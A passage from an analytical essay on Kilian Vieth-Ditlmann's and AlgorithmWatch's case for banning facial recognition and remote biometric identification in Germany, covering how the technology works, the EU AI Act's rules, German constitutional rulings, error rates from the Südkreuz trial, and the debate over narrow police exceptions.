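# Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann on banning facial recognition and remote biometric identification

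## Who Vieth-Ditlmann is, how the technology works and what the law says

Remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance, without their taking part, by comparing their face, voice or gait with stored data. Facial recognition is its best-known form. By early 2023, police, other public authorities or companies had used such systems in most EU countries, according to *Remote biometric identification* (2023), a guide by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups. The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, combines prohibition with supervised police use for certain purposes, and leaves member states free to be stricter. Germany has since debated whether to adopt stricter rules or give the police new powers.

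Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann wants Germany to ban facial recognition and remote biometric identification. He is Head of Policy at AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation in Berlin and Zurich that studies automated decision-making and AI. In May 2024 he was its deputy team lead for policy and advocacy. He worked on surveillance policy earlier in his career. The staff profile, AlgorithmWatch's *Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann*, lists work at the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung on government access to data and the oversight of intelligence services. An older profile, reframe[Tech]'s *Kilian Vieth*, adds that he coordinated the think tank's European Surveillance Reform Initiative. He has degrees in political science and European affairs.

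Vieth-Ditlmann wrote several of his texts with others. In April 2026, he and his AlgorithmWatch colleague Pia Sombetzki asked the German government to withdraw two draft laws and to prohibit biometric mass recognition systems for both public and private bodies (Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026, *Stellungnahme zum „Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit“*).

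He has also written for a coalition, Gesichtserkennung Stoppen ("Stop Facial Recognition"), which began without AlgorithmWatch. Its five members in January 2020 were Digitale Freiheit, the Chaos Computer Club, Digitale Gesellschaft, Digitalcourage and FIfF, an association of computer scientists for peace. According to FIfF's *Bündnis fordert Verbot automatisierter Gesichtserkennung* (2020), they were responding to an interior ministry plan to install automated facial recognition at 135 railway stations and 14 airports. In September 2024 AlgorithmWatch submitted its *Stellungnahme zu den Gesetzentwürfen zur „Verbesserung der Terrorismusbekämpfung“* (2024), which lists Vieth-Ditlmann as its author, to the Bundestag, the federal parliament, on the coalition's behalf.

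The coalition's demand had grown by then. In 2020 its immediate target was cameras in stations and airports. *Gesichtserkennung Stoppen. Jetzt!* (2024), a campaign text by D64, a digital policy association that supports the coalition, calls for a ban without exceptions on facial recognition and every other kind of remote biometric recognition in public, both live and retrospective. D64 proposed that the Bundestag write the ban into the Federal Data Protection Act, which it was revising at the time.

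### How software puts a name to a face

Facial recognition starts with detection, in which software scans a photograph or video frame for regions that look like a face. It cuts them out and usually rotates and scales each one so that the eyes sit in the same place. A crowd scene may yield dozens of these cut-outs, and the people in it don't have to do anything.

A neural network then converts each cut-out into a biometric template, a list of often several hundred numbers that represents the face. Engineers train the network on many pictures of each person, adjusting it until pictures of the same person produce similar lists and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. Unlike a password, the template describes something the person cannot change.

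Next comes comparison. The software takes the template of the unknown face and a stored template and computes a similarity score. A common choice treats the two strings as arrows *a* and *b* in a space with several hundred dimensions and measures the angle between them:

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The score is 1 when the arrows point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Two photographs of the same person almost never score exactly 1, because lighting, age, camera angle and expression change the numbers.

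So someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system reports a match. Raising it produces fewer false matches but misses more of the people the police are looking for. Better software improves this trade-off but doesn't remove it.

The system often gives the operator a ranked list of candidates, the stored faces with the highest scores. Some systems apply a threshold first and may return an empty list. Others always return the top ten or twenty, even when the person sought is not in the database, and an officer must then judge whether any candidate is the right one. Voice and gait recognition follow the same steps, using a voice recording or a person's walk instead of a face.

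### One comparison or millions

A passport gate uses these steps only to check whether the traveller's face matches the picture stored in the document they present. Engineers call this verification, or one-to-one matching. AlgorithmWatch Schweiz's *Verbot des Einsatzes von biometrischen Erkennungssystemen im öffentlich zugänglichen Raum* (2023), a position paper written with two other Swiss groups, gives border control at Zurich airport as its example. Unlocking a phone works the same way. Neither the gate nor the phone needs a central database, although EDRi point out that some border authorities run a separate central check alongside the gate.

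Identification is one-to-many, meaning the system compares an unknown face with everyone in a database, which may be a short watchlist of suspects or a national identity register. The more comparisons it makes, the more likely a false match becomes. If a comparison between two strangers produces a false match with probability *p*, and comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match in a database of *n* strangers is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is one in a million. A false match is then rare at a passport gate, which makes a single comparison, but a search through a million strangers has about a 63 percent chance of producing at least one.

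A camera in a public place multiplies the comparisons again, because the system must compute a template for every person who walks past to find the one being sought. EDRi therefore prefers to call remote identification many-to-many. If 10,000 people pass a camera linked to a watchlist of 1,000, the system makes ten million comparisons, nearly all involving people whom no one suspects of anything. German constitutional lawyers use the term breadth of effect (*Streubreite*) for the number of people a measure affects who gave no cause for it.

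"Remote" is hard to define because no set distance separates remote from near. EDRi's test combines physical distance with the possibility that people do not know about the scan. A traveller who enrols at home and then steps up to an airport kiosk is not undergoing remote identification. If the airport instead uses ceiling cameras to pick out anyone who has not enrolled, everyone in the hall is undergoing it. Running facial recognition on a video of a demonstration also counts as remote, however long ago the demonstration took place.

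That last example is retrospective identification, which uses images or recordings made earlier. Real-time identification happens while the camera is filming, with no significant delay. *Show Your Face and AI Tells Who You Are*, an AlgorithmWatch explainer, complains that nobody has defined the difference between the two. This is only partly true of the AI Act, which defines real-time identification and includes "limited short delays" so that police cannot avoid the rules by waiting a moment. But the definition doesn't specify how many minutes or hours count as a short delay. In the September 2024 statement, AlgorithmWatch used livestreams to show why that could matter. A platform broadcasts an event live and keeps the video online afterwards, and it is unclear when a search of it stops being real-time.

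The German proposals concern biometric internet searches, a variant that needs no police camera. An authority compares the face or voice of a wanted or unknown person with images and recordings openly available online. Anyone pictured online may be among the faces compared.

### What the AI Act forbids and what it allows

The three relevant provisions treat the stages of the process differently. The wording below follows Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act as it has stood since July 2026.

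Article 5(1)(e) prohibits anyone from selling, putting into service or using an AI system that builds or enlarges a facial recognition database by "untargeted scraping" of facial images from the internet or surveillance cameras. Scraping means automated bulk copying. The provision has no exception for the police, but it applies only if an AI system is involved and the collection is untargeted. Its wording covers only facial images, so it doesn't apply to a collection of voices. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the prohibition applies to steps that come before facial recognition itself. It does not cover comparing a face with a lawfully built database, which is why there is a dispute in Germany over whether a biometric internet search can work without a database.

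Article 5(1)(h) is about live identification. It forbids law enforcement authorities to use real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, a term that includes shops and stadiums as well as streets. The prohibition gives way where use is strictly necessary for one of three groups of purposes:

- searching for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons;
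- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable;
- locating or identifying a suspect in one of the offences listed in Annex II of the Act, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

Even then, the police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the specific person they are looking for. They must first assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database, though in an emergency they can register it later. A court or an independent administrative authority must approve each use in advance. In urgent cases, officers may start at once and apply within 24 hours, but if the court or authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and the results. No one may make a decision that has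 adverse legal effects on a person solely because the system reported a match.

Under Article 5(5), a member state must pass a law before its police can use any of these exceptions. The state may permit real-time identification for all of the listed purposes, some of them or none.

The AI Act is less strict about retrospective identification, which it does not prohibit but classes as high-risk and allows under certain conditions. Under Article 26(10), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, police who use such a system to search for a particular suspect or convicted person must obtain authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours, from a court or from an administrative authority whose decision a court can review. They need no authorisation for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" if they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. An officer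 trying to identify a face in a still from a shop camera could plausibly invoke that exemption, and this must be one of the most common uses of the technology.

The paragraph sets no minimum sentence and refers to no list of serious crimes. But it prohibits untargeted use, which it describes as use with no link to an offence, a criminal proceeding, a genuine threat of an offence or the search for a specific missing person. Officers must record every use in the police file, and their authorities must report annually to the regulators.

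The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and its ban on live identification in Article 5(1)(h) binds only law enforcement. A supermarket that scans its customers is instead subject to the General Data Protection Regulation, which forbids the processing of biometric data in principle but allows exceptions. A complete ban of the kind the coalition wants would have to come from national law. Articles 5(5) and 26(10) expressly let member states adopt "more restrictive laws" on remote biometric identification, and campaigners have tried to use this option. In an open letter of 13 March 2024, AlgorithmWatch (2024) and other signatories, including Amnesty International and the Chaos Computer Club, reminded members of the Bundestag that the governing parties' coalition agreement promised a right to anonymity in public spaces and on the internet.

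### Which rules already apply

The prohibitions in Article 5, including those on scraping and real-time identification, have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The conditions on retrospective identification in Article 26 do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Article 26 will now apply to retrospective identification systems from 2 December 2027, under the amended timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. Missing technical standards were among the reasons for the delay, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated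 in October 2026.

The Omnibus left the provisions on scraping and real-time identification unchanged. It added two prohibitions on AI-generated sexual imagery, which are unrelated to this dispute.

For retrospective identification, the 48-hour rule and the ban on untargeted use do not take effect for another year. Until then, national law and the Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's data protection rules for police, set the limits. Article 10 of the directive permits processing biometric data to identify someone only where strictly necessary. AlgorithmWatch argued that the German government had made no attempt to show it met this standard.

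### The German measures in dispute

The biometric powers at issue in Germany all concern internet searches. The 2024 bills would have given them to the Federal Criminal Police Office, the Federal Police, criminal investigators and, for asylum seekers without a valid passport, the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees. A new government took up similar plans in 2025, and civil society groups protested in an open letter, Digitale Gesellschaft's *Es werden alle überwacht* (2025). In criminal proceedings, the 2024 bills allowed a search to identify or locate an accused or other wanted person. The drafts of March 2026, as Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann summarise them, also cover witnesses and let investigators search to establish the facts of a case.

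- 12 September 2024: the Bundestag holds the first reading of the security package (bills 20/12805 and 20/12806).
- 9 March 2026: date of the interior ministry's draft law on digital investigative powers in police work.
- 12 March 2026: the justice ministry publishes its draft on digital investigation, with a new § 98d for the Code of Criminal Procedure.
- March 2026, Federal Police Act: a proposed § 58a would let the Federal Police run biometric internet searches to avert dangers.

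## The case for a complete ban

Vieth-Ditlmann called for a complete ban most plainly on 15 May 2024, at an expert hearing held by the Bundestag's digital affairs committee on implementing the AI Act in Germany. According to the verbatim record (Deutscher Bundestag, *Wortprotokoll der 63. Sitzung*, 2024), he wanted a blanket ban on biometric identification in public spaces, "without exceptions". He said that German law already forbade the practice and that an implementing act should make this unambiguous.

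Related texts differ in what they demand. In the open letter of March 2024, reproduced in Humanistische Union's *Menschenrechte schützen* (2024), 17 organisations asked for a ban on "every form" of remote biometric identification in Germany, whether in public spaces or not. The coalition's statement of September 2024 asked only that the Bundestag strike the disputed powers from two bills. In April 2026, Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann demanded a ban on biometric mass recognition that would also bind private bodies. They called it a *grundsätzliches* ban, an ambiguous word that means "fundamental" in everyday German but that lawyers often use for a general rule that allows exceptions. Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann list none. AlgorithmWatch's lobbying entry of July 2026, in Lobbyregister's *Gemeinwohlorientierte und effektive Umsetzung der EU KI-Verordnung* (2024), again refers to public spaces.

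A ban confined to public spaces might not stop the police from searching Instagram for a face, unless the law treats the platform as a public place. AlgorithmWatch's *Face recognition as a Trojan horse* (2025) does treat it as one. A ban that binds only the state would leave shops and landlords regulated by data protection law. Lina Ehrig of the consumer federation vzbv told the same Bundestag committee that people can hardly enforce their rights under that law, and that video surveillance regularly tops the authorities' complaint statistics. She wanted the ban to cover private operators too.

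### Anonymity and deterrence

At the hearing, Vieth-Ditlmann said that these systems turn everyone into "walking QR codes on two legs". He argued that people need anonymity in public to exercise other rights, such as the right to demonstrate. People may stay at home if they expect the state to be able to identify everyone in a crowd. In his view, the infrastructure alone has this effect, even if the police rarely use it.

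Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann extend the argument to online pictures of people at demonstrations, party events, union rallies, Pride events and church services. Nobody in such a picture can know whether an authority will analyse it years later. AlgorithmWatch adds that journalists' sources may stop talking if they can no longer count on anonymity.

The argument from anonymity depends on scale. People on a street have never been completely anonymous, since a neighbour or a police officer may recognise them, and police already film some demonstrations. But software can attempt to recognise everyone, not just the handful of people an officer would know, with little extra effort per face. The argument therefore has less force against a search for one person in one short recording.

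The argument from deterrence is a prediction about behaviour, and the campaign texts contain no count of people who stayed away. Their most concrete example is Budapest Pride. AlgorithmWatch writes that "President Orbán" planned to identify and prosecute participants with facial recognition, and that only protests from across Europe prevented it. Viktor Orbán was prime minister, not president, and there was more than a plan, because in March 2025 the Hungarian parliament passed a law that banned such marches and let the police use facial recognition to find participants, who risked a fine. The police banned the march, the city of Budapest declared it a municipal event, and a very large crowd took part on 28 June. The police later announced that they would not pursue the participants.

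Budapest shows how quickly a government can use facial recognition against a peaceful assembly once it has the power. It is weaker evidence that the technology deters protesters, since the threat of identification seems to have helped mobilise people. Some may still have stayed at home, particularly those with most to lose if their employer or family found out. Protest in Europe, the size of the crowd and the city's legal manoeuvre may each have influenced the police.

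### Secret searches and permanent features

German constitutional law treats an intrusion as more serious if the state acts secretly, because people cannot challenge a measure they know nothing about. An intrusion is also more serious if it affects many people. Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann argue that a biometric internet search is both secret and broad, since it affects everyone whose face or voice is accessible online.

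The concern about secrecy has a basis in practice. In spring 2024 the public learned from media reports that Berlin prosecutors had used a facial recognition system in several proceedings (Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit, *Berliner Datenschutzbeauftragte stellt Jahresbericht 2024 vor*, 2025). The Chaos Computer Club told the Bundestag's interior committee that police were increasingly using such systems without a legal basis (linus, *CCC calls for ban on biometric surveillance in public spaces*, 2024). A statute could reduce the secrecy by requiring police to notify people and publish statistics. It could do much less to limit how many people are scanned, because software has to compare a stranger's face before it can rule it out.

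Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann also point out that a face or voice pattern stays with a person for life, so a leaked template remains usable. This is a strong argument against large template databases. It is weaker against a camera system that deletes every non-match within a second. It also applies to fingerprints and DNA, which German police collect under conditions set by law.

### What the Constitutional Court requires

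The constitutional argument begins with a 2008 ruling by the Federal Constitutional Court, which struck down laws in Hesse and Schleswig-Holstein that let police scan number plates and compare them with wanted lists. The court held that police may not scan without cause or across the whole road network. At the time, it saw no intrusion on drivers whose plates produced no match, as long as the system deleted the data immediately.

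The court abandoned that view in December 2018, in a case about Bavarian license plate checks. It ruled that a check interferes with the informational self-determination of every driver it covers, including those whose data the system deletes immediately. Defenders of a facial recognition system can therefore no longer say that it affects only the people it flags. The chapter on Germany in *Facial Recognition Technologies in the Public Sector* also cites the 2018 decision.

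In February 2023 the court ruled on laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let police use software to combine and analyse data from separate databases. It found both laws unconstitutional but accepted that such analysis could be lawful under conditions that depend on the kind and amount of data and on what the software can do with them. Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann cite a passage of this judgment to support the point that automated biometric comparison must meet special requirements. They reason that if the state needs strict rules to compare number plates, it needs stricter ones to compare faces.

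That conclusion follows, but the argument for a complete ban requires a further premise. In all three cases, the court rejected particular statutes and explained what a valid one would need.

One possible argument for a complete ban is that no statute could meet the conditions in practice. Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann come close to making it when they argue that the purposes in the drafts are so broad, and the requirements so vague, that lawful use is unrealistic. They add that a search of the internet will inevitably capture the core of private life, which the constitution protects absolutely, for example in photographs of weddings and children's birthday parties. In their view, a duty to delete such pictures does not solve this, because the possibility of collection already creates pressure. In 2024 AlgorithmWatch also objected that the bills set no time or place limits on the images to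 be searched.

They distrust lists of offences for a similar reason. The drafts refer to section 100a of the Code of Criminal Procedure, which lists the serious crimes for which police may intercept telecommunications. Parliament regularly extends this list, so a power tied to it grows without anyone having to debate the power itself. This is a good point, but it isn't enough to justify a complete ban. Parliament could write a separate, shorter list, and a majority that can extend a list can also repeal a ban, although a repeal would be harder to overlook.

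Together, these points make a strong case against the internet searches in the German drafts. They are less persuasive against using a camera to look for ten named people at one station for two hours, which resembles the plate checks the court was prepared to allow.

The other candidate is an absolute limit on surveillance. In its 2010 judgment on telecommunications data, the court said that the state may not totally record and register how citizens exercise their freedom, and counted this among the essentials of the constitutional order. Sombetzki and Vieth-Ditlmann cite the judgment, but only on how serious it is to store data without cause. The passage on total recording would support their argument better. However, the court also accepted that six months of storage could be constitutional under strict conditions. Supporters of a complete ban would have to show that biometric identification,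 added to all other surveillance, crosses the limit.

Parliament does not need such proof to pass a ban, because it may prohibit uses that the constitution permits, and the AI Act allows it to do so. The ban would then rest on a political judgement about what future governments might do with the technology, and people who accept every ruling cited here can still reject the ban. *Polizeiliche Gesichtserkennung*, a research report on the human rights problems of facial recognition, sets out the legal requirements a statute on police use would have to meet.

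### Südkreuz and the arithmetic of false alarms

AlgorithmWatch also cites misidentification as a reason for a ban, though Vieth-Ditlmann did not do so in his opening statement to the committee. The organization writes that a test at Berlin's Südkreuz station wrongly classified about one person in 200 as wanted, "which corresponds to 600 false reports per day". These figures imply about 120,000 passers-by a day.

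The Federal Police ran the test from August 2017 to July 2018 with software from three companies. In the first six months, the software compared faces in the live video with good photographs of 312 volunteers, according to Bundesregierung's *Test zur biometrischen Gesichtserkennung am Bahnhof Berlin-Südkreuz* (2018). In the second half, it used reference pictures of 201 volunteers from the station's ordinary surveillance cameras. The volunteers carried transponders that showed when they had actually walked past.

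The error rates appear in the Bundesregierung's *Ergebnisse des Pilotprojekts zur biometrischen Gesichtserkennung am Bahnhof Berlin Südkreuz* (2018), in which Left party members of the Bundestag quote the Federal Police's final report and the government answers their questions. In the first phase, the three systems combined recognised 76.7 percent of the volunteers and produced false matches for 0.67 percent of people, or one in 149. The members of parliament applied this rate to an assumed 90,000 travellers a day to estimate roughly 600 daily false alarms. The "one in 200" figure is closer to the rate implied by the government's count of 4,397 false matches among about 930,000 people checked in the same phase.

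Both of AlgorithmWatch's figures can be traced to a source, but they shouldn't be combined. According to the government, about 106,000 people passed through the station each day, and the test cameras filmed only about 26,000 of them. At 0.67 percent, that makes 174 false alarms a day. A larger installation would produce more, and the final report projected 1,020 a day for 15 cameras and 15,000 people. That estimate presumably counts repeated passages by the same people, since the second phase's false match rate of 0.34 percent would give only 51 false alarms for 15,000 people.

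What matters to the officer at the screen is how many alarms are true. If *n* people pass, *w* of them are wanted, the system recognises a share *h* of the wanted and falsely matches a share *f* of the rest, then

share of true alarms = wh / (wh + (n − w)f)

Suppose that ten wanted people pass in a day, which is generous for one station.

| Basis of the calculation | People filmed | False alarms | True alarms | Share true |
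|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlgorithmWatch's figures, with the first-phase recognition rate | 120,000 | 600 | 7.7 | 1.3% |
| First phase, systems combined | 26,000 | 174 | 7.7 | 4.2% |
| Second phase, a match by any system counts | 26,000 | 88 | 8 | 8.3% |
| Second phase, systems must agree | 26,000 | 0.05 | 6.7 | 99% |

In the first three rows, more than nine alarms in ten concern the wrong person. With one wanted person a day instead of ten, the share of correct alarms in the first phase drops below half a percent. But the last row undermines the argument, because the police could have had very few false alarms even in 2018 by requiring the systems to agree. The false match rate then fell to 0.00018 percent, or about one false alarm in three weeks, though the systems missed a third of the volunteers.

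A watchlist longer than the 312 names used in the Südkreuz test would produce more false matches. The government expected officers to spot errors by comparing the two pictures, so that the traveller would notice nothing, but it confirmed that the test had not examined this step. AlgorithmWatch assumes that people wrongly flagged face unpleasant checks, though the test did not measure how often that would happen.

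### Accuracy and bias today

The Südkreuz results are eight years old and provide little evidence about current software. London's Metropolitan Police scanned about 3.1 million faces live in the year to September 2025 and counted ten false alerts out of roughly 2,000 alerts. That is about one false alert per 300,000 faces, far below the rates behind AlgorithmWatch's claim. The count doesn't include wanted people the system failed to recognize.

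Bias has proved more persistent. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in London were Black, although ten cases are too few to establish a rate. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the software that British police use to search stored photographs, and the government published the results in December 2025. At a low threshold, searches for people who were not in the database returned a false match in 0.04 percent of cases for white subjects, 4.0 percent for Asian subjects and 5.5 percent for Black subjects. For Black women the figure was 9.9 percent. The Südkreuz trial could not have revealed such differences. When asked for a breakdown of the volunteers by skin colour, the German government gave none and said only that they mirrored the station's travellers.

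A single error can also do harm that a low average error rate does not show. Austrian members of parliament asked interior minister Gerhard Karner about David P., who had come under suspicion through what they called faulty facial recognition, according to Karner's reply (2024). They cited a justice ministry answer that gave the match rate as 85 percent. The interior ministry later put it at 76.64 percent, according to Parlament Österreich (2024). Such a percentage is a similarity score, which a prosecutor could easily mistake for the probability that the images show the same man.

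If engineers eliminated both the errors and the differences in accuracy between groups, the argument from false alarms would disappear, along with part of the argument from discrimination. Vieth-Ditlmann told the committee that these systems always discriminate, "intentionally or unintentionally". Intentional discrimination would still be possible, because police could place the cameras in particular neighbourhoods or fill the watchlists with particular groups. A perfect system would also reduce anonymity more than a poor one, because the software would no longer miss people in a crowd. The objections about secrecy and breadth of effect would be unchanged. A campaign that relies on Südkreuz therefore depends on the argument most likely to become outdated as the technology improves.

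### The petition and public opinion

AlgorithmWatch's petition against biometric mass surveillance, run with the campaign group Campact, had collected more than 50,000 signatures by October 2025. That shows organised support, but the signatories are self-selected and amount to fewer than one in a thousand people in Germany. In the Bundestag, the Left party has tabled a motion by Vogtschmidt, Bünger and colleagues, *Für öffentliche Räume ohne automatisierte biometrische Erkennungssysteme*, which criticises the lack of a clear ban in the AI Act.

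Survey research explains who wants a ban better than it measures how many people do. Kieslich and Lünich (2024), in *Regulating AI-Based Remote Biometric Identification*, surveyed 983 German citizens online in June and July 2023. Each read one of four scenarios in which police used the technology, live or afterwards, to find criminals or to protect a public event. The respondents came from a volunteer panel and do not represent the population.

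Neither the timing nor the purpose made a significant difference to support for a ban. This fits the campaigners' refusal to treat live and retrospective identification differently, but Kieslich and Lünich caution that respondents may not have been able to tell the risks apart. The belief that the technology discriminates was most strongly associated with support for a ban (a standardised coefficient of 0.41, where 0 means no association). Trust in the police (−0.25) and trust in AI (−0.18) were associated with lower support. People who had heard of the AI Act were somewhat more likely to favour a ban.

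## Whether exceptions for police can be kept narrow

Supporters of limited police use point to emergencies, such as a child abduction or intelligence that an attacker is on the way to a railway station. In their examples, the police have a photograph and cameras already cover the place, but officers cannot check every face on every screen. A complete ban would stop the police from using software that can do so.

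EU governments made this case in the negotiations on the AI Act. In their common position of December 2022, they wanted to let police use live identification for a few purposes they considered strictly necessary. The European Parliament voted in June 2023 for a ban on live identification without these exceptions, but the governments largely prevailed in the final talks that December. Recital 33, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, accepts police use only in "exhaustively listed and narrowly defined situations" where a substantial public interest outweighs the risks. Police also need approval from a court or independent authority, and Article 5(2) requires limits on time, place and the people sought.

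In Germany, the CDU/CSU and the SPD have governed together since May 2025. Their coalition agreement endorses retrospectively comparing faces with images on the internet, for certain purposes and within constitutional limits. Supporters of such searches often cite Daniela Klette, an alleged former member of the Red Army Faction, a left-wing terrorist group. A journalist found recent pictures of her with a commercial face search engine months before police arrested her in Berlin in February 2024, after more than 30 years in hiding. Police representatives asked why investigators could not use such tools when any member of the public could.

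The best evidence that live identification is useful comes from London. The Metropolitan Police counted 962 arrests from live facial recognition in the year to September 2025, or about one for every 3,300 faces scanned. Nobody knows how many of these people the police would have caught anyway. The AI Act doesn't bind British police, who search for a wider range of people than it would allow.

The Act's safeguards restrict whom the police may look for, but the cameras still scan everyone who passes. If cameras filmed as many people a day as in the Südkreuz test, a two-hour order would cover about 2,200 people on average, while a permanent installation would make about 9.5 million scans a year. Time limits therefore matter at least as much as the list of permitted purposes.

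The list of offences in Annex II also covers more than kidnapping and terrorism. It includes drug trafficking, and German narcotics law punishes ordinary dealing with up to five years in prison, which is above the Act's four-year threshold. Police could therefore use live identification to find a street dealer if a court accepted that the search was strictly necessary and proportionate. Vogtschmidt and colleagues still go too far when they write that the Act allows live identification of anyone merely suspected of a crime, because the offence must appear in Annex II.

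Whether the exceptions stayed narrow would depend largely on how closely judges examined applications. In a study of telephone interception in Germany published in 2003, the legal scholars Otto Backes and Christoph Gusy found that judges almost never refused a request. The study is old, and police may have applied only when they had a good case. Still, a judge who has little time and hears only from the police is a weak check. The Act also lets officers start before approval in urgent cases, and terrorist threats are usually urgent.

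### The hearing of May 2024

Vieth-Ditlmann's objections to the exceptions met little opposition when he presented them at the Bundestag hearing of 15 May 2024. None of the nine invited speakers represented the police, and only the Left and the Greens asked about biometric identification. The CDU/CSU and SPD members asked about supervisory authorities, staffing and working life.

Anke Domscheit-Berg of the Left asked him why live and retrospective identification violate people's rights in similar ways. According to the Deutscher Bundestag record, he replied that there was no sensible or logical distinction between the two, since both intimidate people, invite abuse and carry the same risks of discrimination. He also named two dangers specific to retrospective use. Police have more time to analyse recordings thoroughly, for example to build profiles of people's behaviour, and the authorities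 have a reason to keep all recordings for longer because any of them might prove useful later.

Hamburg offers an example of both. After the G20 summit of July 2017, police there collected a huge amount of video from their own cameras, public transport and members of the public, and searched it for suspected rioters with software called Videmo 360. The software computed templates of everyone whose face it could detect, including residents and peaceful protesters. The city's data protection commissioner ordered the police to delete the templates. An administrative court overturned the order in 2019, but the police deleted the database in 2020, almost three years after the summit.

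Even so, Vieth-Ditlmann's claim that the distinction makes no sense is too broad. An officer who compares one face from a shop camera with police photographs of people arrested before scans far fewer bystanders than a live camera does. But the Hamburg search scanned more people than a short live operation would. The number of people scanned depends less on the delay than on whether the police start from one face or from a crowd.

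He also told the committee that German law provided no basis for either form. David Roth-Isigkeit, a professor of public law in Speyer, agreed that the authorities could no longer use the provisions they had partly relied on. German police have nonetheless compared pictures of unknown suspects with their own photo database since 2008. They cite a general provision on data matching in the Code of Criminal Procedure.

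Vieth-Ditlmann wanted the Bundestag to settle the matter in the law implementing the AI Act, and Kilian Groß of the European Commission confirmed that member states could do this. Groß added that national law may restrict the use of AI systems but not their sale, because restricting sales would break up the single market. Germany could therefore ban police from using the software, but companies could still sell it there.

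The ban Vieth-Ditlmann described would also cover supermarkets, department stores and petrol stations, as well as public bodies outside law enforcement such as schools and universities. He argued that data protection law already prohibits these uses and that the new law need only spell this out. Roth-Isigkeit thought that the federal parliament could ban private use at any time. He saw police use as more complicated because the federal states are responsible for averting dangers and can pass their own laws within the limits of the AI Act. A federal ban might therefore bind the Federal Police but leave most German police forces free to act under state law. Roth-Isigkeit suggested using the federal power over criminal law instead, which he called a somewhat creative solution.

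The government hasn't taken up the proposal. According to Vogtschmidt and colleagues, the implementing bill that the cabinet approved contains no restriction on remote biometric identification.

### When live identification ends

The conditions for live use protect people only if police cannot avoid them by waiting. At the hearing, Vieth-Ditlmann called the undefined delay a gateway for circumventing the ban. In the coalition's statement of September 2024, which he wrote for AlgorithmWatch, he also argued that nothing in the bills would prevent police from capturing an event streamed on YouTube and searching the recording after a short delay.

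The statement also found a more direct gap. The 2024 bills excluded real-time comparison for images and video but not for voices, so police could have searched a live stream for someone's voice while that person was still speaking. The Bundestag could have closed this gap by adding a word or two, but the question of delay is harder to resolve.

Recital 95 of the AI Act sets out the principle that the conditions for retrospective use must not provide a basis for circumventing the ban on live use and its strict exceptions. Vieth-Ditlmann acknowledged this at the hearing, and the statement quotes the passage. The recital also assumes that police search a "closed data set" of lawfully acquired video, which the statement cites as a further argument against searching the whole internet.

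A recital helps courts interpret the articles but is not binding, and recital 95 gives no number of minutes for a significant delay. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, which Vieth-Ditlmann did not have in 2024, offer a rule of thumb that a delay is significant at least once the person has probably left the place where the camera recorded them. Under this test, searching the stream during a demonstration would be live identification, and searching it that evening would be retrospective. This makes the boundary reasonably clear for most events, although the guidelines do not bind the courts.

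The objection still applies even if the boundary is clear. A delay of several hours may make a search useless in a kidnapping, but it makes almost no difference when police want to find out who attended a demonstration, because the list of names is just as useful the next morning. They would still need a link to an offence or a threat, but at a large demonstration someone usually commits an offence. The distinction between live and retrospective use therefore protects protesters much less than the strict wording of the live ban suggests.

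This is the most convincing part of Vieth-Ditlmann's case, but it supports other responses besides a complete ban. Under Article 26(10), Germany could apply the conditions for live identification, including the closed list of purposes and prior approval by a judge, to any retrospective search of a crowd. Police would then have no advantage in waiting to search the footage, but they could still look for an abducted child.

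### Saxony, Frankfurt and Ulm

Saxony's police use PerIS (*Personen-Identifikations-System*), a system they acquired to fight cross-border property crime. Its cameras, some of them in parked vehicles, photograph the number plates of passing cars and the faces of the people inside. Software then compares the faces with pictures of suspects. The Berlin prosecutors whose use of facial recognition became public in spring 2024 had borrowed this system. Vogtschmidt and colleagues cite a 2024 netzpolitik.org report that Saxony's police admitted using facial recognition in 21 proceedings.

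According to press reports, PerIS compares a photograph within a few seconds of taking it, which makes it a better test of the boundary between real-time and retrospective use than the live stream. The "limited short delays" in the Act's definition of real time should cover a few seconds. But the driver has left the place where the camera took the picture by then, so an authority that applied the Commission's rule of thumb literally could call the search retrospective. The prohibition on live use did not yet apply in 2024. A force that ran such a system in the same way today would need a law under Article 5(5) or a generous reading of the guidelines.

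PerIS supports the claim that exceptions spread, since a tool for fighting border crime in one region was later used in investigations in another state. It is weaker evidence on whether a well-drafted exception would spread, because neither state had passed a law setting specific conditions for using the system in criminal investigations.

Hesse does have such a law for live use. In summer 2025 it became the first German state to use live facial recognition in regular operation, in the district around Frankfurt's main station. Its police law allows searches for missing people, victims of abduction or trafficking, and people who pose a serious threat, and requires a judge's approval. This is close to what supporters of limited use want. Vogtschmidt and colleagues call it a *Dammbruch*, the breaking of a dam, and note that German interior ministers discussed facial recognition in football stadiums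 that year.

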